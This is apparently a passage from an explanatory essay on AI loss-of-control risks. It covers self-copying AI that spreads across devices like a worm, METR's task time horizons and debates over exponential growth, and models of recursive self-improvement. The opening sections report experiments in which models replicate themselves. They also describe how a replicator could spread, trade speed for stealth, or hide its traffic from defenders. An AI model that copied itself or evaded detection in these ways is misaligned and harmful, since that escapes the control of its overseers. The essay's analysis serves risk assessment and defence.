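Suppose an adaptable replicator can enter a type of device in five equally useful ways, and its reproduction number is 3. Closing one of them lowers the number to 2.4, and defenders must close four to bring it below 1. A worm that could use only one of the five would stop spreading as soon as defenders closed that one.

Anthropic found some evidence that copies can get better at their work. Centrum.cz reports that when Qwen3.5-9B passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up the software rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent. The weights did not change, so this is a modest kind of adaptation. But if everything else stays the same, nearly doubling the success rate also nearly doubles the reproduction number.

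Defenders might be able to remove most copies of a self-copying AI without a central switch, as they did with the Code Red and Slammer worms. They would have to work device by device or persuade network operators to block the traffic. That work took years against Conficker. Anthropic wants people to make devices harder to infect, but also to prepare for a world in which self-copying AI is "here to stay".

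The size of the weights would help defenders. According to TechRadar, Anthropic argues that a replicator has to choose between spreading quickly and staying hidden, because each copy may involve sending several gigabytes to a new device, and splitting a model across devices creates constant traffic between them. An internet provider could look for both kinds of traffic. However, O'Reilly's point about noisy transfers applies best to companies that monitor their networks, since few people monitor devices such as televisions at home.

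Some designs would avoid much of this traffic. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the model downloaded weights from a public website instead of sending them from the previous machine. These downloads look more like normal use, but the website's operators could notice and block them.

Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine spreading and uses an AI model only when something unexpected happens. Most infected devices would not need a model. The hybrid could grow much faster than Anthropic's replicator and still adapt, so it seems more worrying than a television that takes days to install a language model on a neighbouring device.

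### The number nobody has measured

Whether any of these replicators would spread depends on its reproduction number against real defences, which can be written as

R = m × f × p

where m is the number of machines a copy tries before somebody removes it, f is the share of those machines that are suitable and open to attack, and p is the chance of completing the copy on such a machine.

The Palisade experiments measured p. Every trial included a suitable machine, so f was 1, and nobody was trying to find and remove the copies, so the experiments didn't measure m. Anthropic's network test had the same limits. The Toronto group used more realistic flaws, but an isolated test network can't show how many machines on the internet have those flaws or how soon the machines' owners would react.

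Suppose Qwen3.6-27B makes one attempt an hour, succeeds on a third of suitable machines and survives for ten days. Each copy then makes 240 attempts, so the model spreads if more than one in 80 of the machines it tries is suitable. If defenders find each copy within a day, it makes at most 24 attempts, and more than one in eight machines must be suitable.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding powerful servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, because few machines on the internet have the right chips. A newly discovered flaw in software that many such servers use could suddenly raise f, at least until their owners patched it.

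Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that nobody yet knows how likely autonomous spread is, only that the chance is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". A useful next experiment would give defenders the tools companies normally have, let them remove copies, and count how many new copies each one makes before the defenders find it. In 2025, the AI Security Institute named end-to-end tests under realistic security as a direction for future work, but warned that they would be hard to build because real systems are complex.

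## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially

AI systems could escape people's control without copying themselves if their capabilities grew faster than people could prepare for. The best-known evidence that capability grows exponentially comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, California.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI models a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It also pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the measure of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

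P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because P is exactly one half when t equals h. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and a third of the time on tasks twice as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who knew the code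 would often be much quicker.

### The series so far

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
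| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too uncertain to give |

The doubling time depends on the starting year. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, those rates would produce about 13-fold, 48-fold and 300-fold growth.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical fit, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, only a third of a doubling. A doubling time of about four months is a fair summary of the recent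 pace. This fits the table, where the horizon grew 5.3-fold in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, or one doubling every 113 days.

By early 2026 the best models were getting too good for the test to measure reliably. METR estimated that only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, the set can't show the limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the jump to 12 hours could therefore be a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. METR now labels any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

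People who extrapolated the trend have still tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

On 20 November 2026, METR reported results on longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Performance on tasks that a computer can check is still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were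 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### One kind of progress, three curves

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. The best score has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the company's figures.

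That is a straight line, unlike METR's curve, but both measures reflect the same progress. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, about five points on the index went with one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or every four months.

The table follows an imaginary model series that improves at this rate, starting from a one-hour horizon and with β equal to 1.

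| Months | Index points gained | Time horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 hours | 20% |
| 8 | 10 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 12 | 15 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 20 | 16 hours | 67% |
| 20 | 25 | 32 hours | 80% |
| 24 | 30 | 64 hours | 89% |

The second column follows a straight line, the third an exponential, and the last an S-curve that will level off below 100 percent. A writer could therefore cite the second as evidence of steady progress, the third as evidence of an explosion, or the last as evidence of an approaching plateau.

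Equal multiples of hours are not equally hard to gain, although hours look like the most natural of the three units. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and late 2024, so part of that period's fast growth may come from measuring progress in hours. That doesn't explain the growth in 2025, when the horizon kept doubling about every four months even though doublings had become harder.

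In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted competing curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On the index, the acceleration appears as a straight line that became steeper in 2024.

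For control, I think the shape of the growth curve matters much less than when AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. Suppose a system becomes dangerous once it can carry out an attack that would take an expert 64 hours. In the table, that happens in month 24 on both the index and the horizon. The argument for fear starts from exponential growth, but linear growth in capability would be just as worrying if it reached the dangerous level before the response was ready.

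Some large errors also look smaller when expressed as dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But it could be biased if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

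### Tidy tasks and real work

A more serious complaint is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messier ones. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons in other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer.

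Naam compares the benchmarks with records of how staff at Google and OpenAI use their own companies' models. Google's models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of 16 minutes, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. People who know the work well might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which would explain part of the gap.

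A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At a 23 percent success rate, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. This is a rough reading, because OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

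Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. Their unreliability limits how much work a company can leave to them, but it limits an attacker less, since someone who can try a hundred times may need only one success.

### A curve that was supposed to have bent

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the data for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, fell on 6 June 2025.

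Whether growth looks exponential depends heavily on how the fit measures error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and his co-authors minimised the error in minutes. A ten-minute error counts the same whether the true horizon is two minutes or three hours, so the few most recent models determine the result. This gives little weight to the years when the horizon grew from seconds to minutes, which provide much of the evidence for doubling.

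A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. Around the curve's inflection point, METR's time horizons were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the ceiling must be about three and a half hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 4.8 hours on the same tasks, though with a very wide range. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about four hours even at 80 percent success. METR's newer task set gives somewhat higher figures, but the difference is far too small to reconcile the curve with these results.

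Ge and his co-authors also proposed a more interesting model with two parts:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the ability of the base model, R is what it gains from reasoning (zero for models that don't reason), and the two γs are constants. B and R each follow their own S-curve. Because they multiply, reasoning can keep the total growing after base models slow down, much as one kind of hardware took over from another in Kurzweil's account of computing. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, after which growth would need another breakthrough.

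This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, so only later results can show which is more accurate. So far those results favour continued growth. METR found no plateau on checkable tasks in its November update, and GPT-6 Astra set a new high score on Epoch AI's index in September. But these results cover only a few months, and a slowdown that began in the summer might still be hard to see.

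The claim about base models looks weaker. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The paper also gives a wider range of eight minutes to an hour, because Astra came close to the top of the test. Even eight minutes would exceed the same researchers' earlier forecast, which used data up to April 2026 and expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028. This is not a clean test of B, because training a model to reason may also improve its answers without written reasoning.

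Ge and his co-authors wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible and did not claim to have shown that a plateau was coming. They were right that exponential forecasts are fragile, but their own S-curve is at least as fragile.

### Where the ceiling would have to be

Many people point out that AI's growth must eventually level off, because nothing grows exponentially for ever and AI depends on limited supplies of chips, electricity, data and money. That protects people only if growth levels off before AI becomes dangerous, and knowing that a limit exists isn't enough to tell whether it will. The spread of the Slammer worm also followed an S-curve, but it levelled off only after the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines.

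The argument therefore needs a specific limit and a reason to think it is low. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) offers one limit, based on how developers allocate their compute. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, could expand very quickly while it used a small share of total compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Time horizons would then keep doubling, but more slowly.

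Others expect AI to level off near the ability of a very clever person who has read everything, because models learn from what people have written. This argument is weaker where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning then lets a model learn from solutions that no person wrote down. The argument is harder to dismiss for work that depends on judgment, and METR's failed evaluation designs give it some support.

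Existing AI abilities could keep getting cheaper even if there were a low ceiling on ability. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, who were all at Google DeepMind when they did the work, estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would keep falling at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

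### Inputs and outputs

More than a decade ago, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, denied that AI was improving exponentially. In The Technium's *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, he recalled asking AI researchers about it. They could point to exponential growth in inputs such as processors and training data, but nobody had a measure of intelligence that kept doubling. He concluded that AI was improving steadily and that people would have decades to correct its mistakes.

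The inputs have gone on growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, and spending on it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying all three gives the growth in "effective compute":

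1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

which they round down to tenfold a year.

Kelly's factual claim is out of date, because the time horizon is a measure that doubles, but his distinction is still useful. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, a little more slowly than effective compute. On Epoch AI's index, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. On both measures, developers have to keep multiplying the inputs to maintain the pace.

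If spending on compute stopped growing while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. If capability follows effective compute, its doubling time would stretch from four months to a little over six. The slowdown might be larger, since researchers also use compute to find better algorithms. Limits on chips and data centres could also slow AI's improvement.

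Kelly was wrong to infer that steady progress gives people decades. Linear progress of 15 points a year covers the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in about 20 months.

The line may also be getting steeper at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company and reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's own version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's public gains came from catching up with its rivals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump followed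 by a return to the old pace, but results from the unreleased models do not.

### A rule that takes two years

Legislators may need two years to make a rule and put it into force. A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold in that time, so a rule drafted with 16-hour tasks in mind would take effect when the leading systems could complete 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work. The growth would be only 13-fold with METR's slowest doubling time and about 300-fold with its fastest, so the drafters can't predict the time horizon to within a factor of 20.

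Harm depends on whether an AI system can do particular things, so a horizon 64 times as long does not make it 64 times as dangerous. On Epoch AI's index, the same progress is a gain of 30 points, which doesn't translate directly into danger either. A system that can't quite break into a power company's network does no damage there. One more doubling might let it break in, and the next three might add little danger if the company's defenders had the same tools. It would be more useful for legislators to ask which dangerous tasks are within six doublings of what AI can do now, and to make a developer's duties depend on what its systems can do when the rule takes effect.

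## Whether AI that improves AI could run away

A time horizon that doubles every four months is hard for legislators to keep up with, but at least the doubling time is constant. If AI systems do more and more of the research behind their successors, the doubling time could shorten.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and many use the term even when AI only helps people with AI research.

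"Unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even AI that did all of its own research might not cause an explosion. New ideas could become too hard to find, or the research could be held up by the lack of something AI can't supply.

An explosion would be dangerous partly because people would have no time to steer it. AI Impacts says that people need time to notice a problem when it appears, respond before it grows and understand a situation before choosing, among other things. It also quotes Joe Carlsmith, who worries that if very capable systems arrive soon after the first clear warnings, researchers and policymakers will have little time to take those warnings into account. AI Impacts also lists the objection that deliberate steering may not have played a large part in civilisation's survival.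 That may be so, but it took a deliberate campaign to eradicate smallpox.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives reasons for fear that are specific to AI. He expects faster research to speed up AI's abilities more than safety work or public debate. A system with bad aims could corrupt every later system it helped to build. If AI improved more between releases, people would lose the chance to learn from moderately dangerous systems, and a developer a few months ahead could end up far beyond its rivals. None of this requires an explosion in the mathematical sense. If AI made research ten times as fast, twenty years' worth of progress would happen in the two years it took to pass a law.

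### An equation for feedback

Many recent models start from the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is AI's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. When A doubles, the speed of improvement rises 1.4-fold if r is 0.5, twofold if r is 1 and 2.8-fold if r is 1.5. For any r other than 1, starting from A = 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 + (1 − r) × k × t)^(1/(1 − r))

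With k = 1 per year, it gives these values:

| r | After 1 year | After 1.8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.7 | 6.0 | About 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 100 | None, because A becomes infinite after 2 years |

Exponential growth is what economists call a knife-edge case, because the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r − 1), stays constant only if r is exactly 1. If r is slightly lower, the rate gradually falls, and if r is slightly higher, A becomes infinite on a definite date. The difference can take a long time to show. After ten years, A is about 13,800 with r at 0.99 and about 37,600 with r at 1.01, and no measure of AI's ability is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases.

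Steady exponential growth is still common, because something outside the loop usually keeps growing too. The economist Charles Jones explained technological progress this way in 1995. New ideas get harder to find, but the number of people looking for them keeps rising. AI developers have also kept adding chips and staff, so their exponential progress so far doesn't show that r is close to 1.

Hardly anyone expects a real system to reach infinity. Ord thinks one likely limit is the generation time, the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. An AI agent might rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research. Better pretraining (the long first stage of a model's training) takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. If every trip round the loop takes at least a week, for example, there can be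 at most 52 improvements a year, which can't add up to an infinite improvement if each one is finite.

That rules out infinity but not very fast growth. Suppose capability rises by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. It would grow 310-fold in a year, though growth of this kind never reaches infinity on any date. Ord expects roughly this kind of growth to settle into a faster exponential once AI does all the research at machine speed, and then to level off. The ceiling might come from chips, algorithms or a shortage of training data for skills that are hard to put into words. Genewein and colleagues also expect friction to bend the curve into an S, but say that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin.

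Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. A time horizon, for example, becomes infinite when a system stops failing at the kind of task being tested, but that system might still be unable to learn a new job.

### Two things have to improve together

In the equation, capability is a single number. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, divides it in two in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He uses "capability" for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" for how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. He separates them because in the usual models, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. He finds it implausible, for example, that enough first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT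 models.

Making AI more efficient is not enough by itself for AI progress to run away. Suppose AI does nine tenths of research tasks almost instantly, the rest still need people, and no task can stand in for another. Even if all the human researchers move to the remaining tenth, research goes at most ten times as fast, however many AI workers there are. Making AI more capable is not enough by itself either. If AI learns more tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and the number of AI workers doesn't rise.

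Both also have to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Tadepalli's model, AI research speeds itself up indefinitely, with no more chips or people, only if two ratios both exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = g_α / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and g_α is the rate at which the share of work that needs people shrinks. The last term, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, with 0 meaning not at all.

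Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research effort about 2.4-fold (continuous rates of 0.92 and 0.86). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, which means that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time developers double their total research. To keep the process going, it needs to become at least twice as efficient with each doubling.

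The capability return is 3.45, which looks much safer. To calculate it, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and task lengths to estimate that AI takes over about 60 percent of the work still left to people each time the horizon doubles. That percentage may be too high, because METR's set has few very long tasks and real research has many. But even if the share of long tasks is at the top of his range and his other inputs are unchanged, the return is still about 1.4.

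When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that vary widely. Prices of open-weight models imply that efficiency roughly triples each year, but one study that counted only the gains available to models of every size found an improvement of about 9 percent a year. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

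The model includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute they would need for training and experiments, which may be harder to do without. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Even a million AI researchers might not get much done if they had to wait for the same chips.

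It is unclear how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading AI companies to estimate how easily one can replace the other. According to Tadepalli, the paper's answers range from hardly at all to quite easily.

Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is likely to cause growth spurts. They expect it to help most where a computer can easily check the result, as with the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, AI can at most make it twice as fast. Progress could therefore accelerate for a year or so, look like the start of an explosion and then slow down.

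### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions behind belief in an intelligence explosion have too little support. He disputes the strong claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model he criticises, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence.

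He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He attributes the growing difficulty to the problems that remain, whoever works on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

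He also doubts that more computing power brings a proportional gain in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in ability decided whether someone designed a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that Turing worked when the easy discoveries were still available, so his example can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. It is also doubtful that Turing's ability to design machines was only slightly above average.

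Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, also suggests a good reply to his argument. Chips kept improving exponentially for four decades while ideas got harder to find, because the industry kept putting more people and money into research. Chip companies had to hire those extra engineers, whereas better AI itself supplies more AI researchers. The models of Tadepalli and of Cunningham and colleagues already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and test whether the extra researchers can outpace it.

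Ord's discussion of scales weakens the point about chess. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad could fairly respond that this doesn't make "more intelligent" any less vague.

His argument about bottlenecks is stronger, since one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. But two economists who worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

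Thorstad makes a good case against confident forecasts of godlike machines, but he does much less to show that AI development will stay slow enough to control. A tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if it lasted only two or three years.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop. They ask how much each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research, and find that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if the answer is at least 15 percent. The condition is

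return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The last term is 6.5, the number of points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

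Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 percent per point, so they conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. This estimate relies on AI companies' own reports of how much AI helps their engineers. The threshold is uncertain too. According to one of the sources they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the estimated gain would already exceed it.

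Multiplying 9 percent by 6.5 gives about 0.59, which works much like a reproduction number for improvements. Each one leads to another 0.59 times as large, then to a smaller one, and the chain dies out. Even so, the whole chain adds up to

1 / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4

times the original improvement. Feedback too weak to sustain itself could therefore still make progress much faster.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) works out a reproduction number of this kind in detail. The number compares how much each gain in AI helps the next round of research with how much harder that round has become. Adding staff or chips speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily change the number, so fast progress doesn't prove that the number is above 1.

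It can also pass 1 before anyone notices. However fast a laboratory works, its improvements can't compound faster than it turns them into new systems, so the extra progress they bring takes at least

generation time × ln 2 / ln R

to double, where R is the reproduction number. If R is 1.2 and a new generation takes six months, that is nearly two years. At the start, such growth would look much like ordinary progress.

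A company can't settle the question from its own results either, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements in the laboratory that made it and 0.5 in the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also says its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In tests the companies reported, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation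 problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

Anthropic's index of AI-led research is more systematic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) divides the company's research into 378 kinds of task and weights each by the staff time it takes. Claude "led" under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic reported these figures itself, used its own models to make the ratings, and has not published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

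Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. That is what one would expect if AI helped only with the tasks it leads. Suppose those tasks took no time at all and the staff moved to the other 74 percent of the work. Research would then be

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. But AI also helps with work that people lead, and METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company is too uncertain to settle whether progress has doubled in speed. And a steady doubling of speed would still not be an explosion, which requires the speed to keep rising.

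Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading fits less well with OpenAI's later figures, which show rising success rates but are also self-reported.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers were more worried in a September 2026 paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's trend leads to a similar estimate, since a time horizon that kept doubling every four months would reach about ten months of full-time work by then. The two forecasts may not be independent, and both depend on skill at well-defined tasks carrying over to long projects that need judgment.

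### Proposals to slow down

If AI research might speed up faster than people can respond, one remedy is to limit its speed. Ord's suggestions include a monthly cap on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set capability levels and bans on some forms of recursive self-improvement. He also wants leading developers to report their generation times.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) argued for slowing down, and the idea got much more attention in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would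 match it, according to the news agency ANI.

Outside evaluators could check the companies' own figures, which are most of the available evidence, though they would not slow anything down by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they would like to see, including how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies and how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI.

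Coordination could make a larger difference. If the time horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow eightfold rather than 64-fold while legislators spent two years on a rule.

Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that a general slowdown is unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. But delaying a product need not stop the feedback loop, which runs on models used inside companies, and those can keep improving in the meantime. President Trump also objected to a slowdown, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Rival companies that agree to slow down together may also violate competition law unless a government approves the arrangement.

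Regulators would also have to decide what to limit. In Burtsev's model, cutting chips or staff delays progress, but improvements may keep amplifying one another at the lower speed. Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency instead, since his model can't produce an explosion if the efficiency return stays at or below 1. On his main estimate, the return would have to fall by only about 6 percent.

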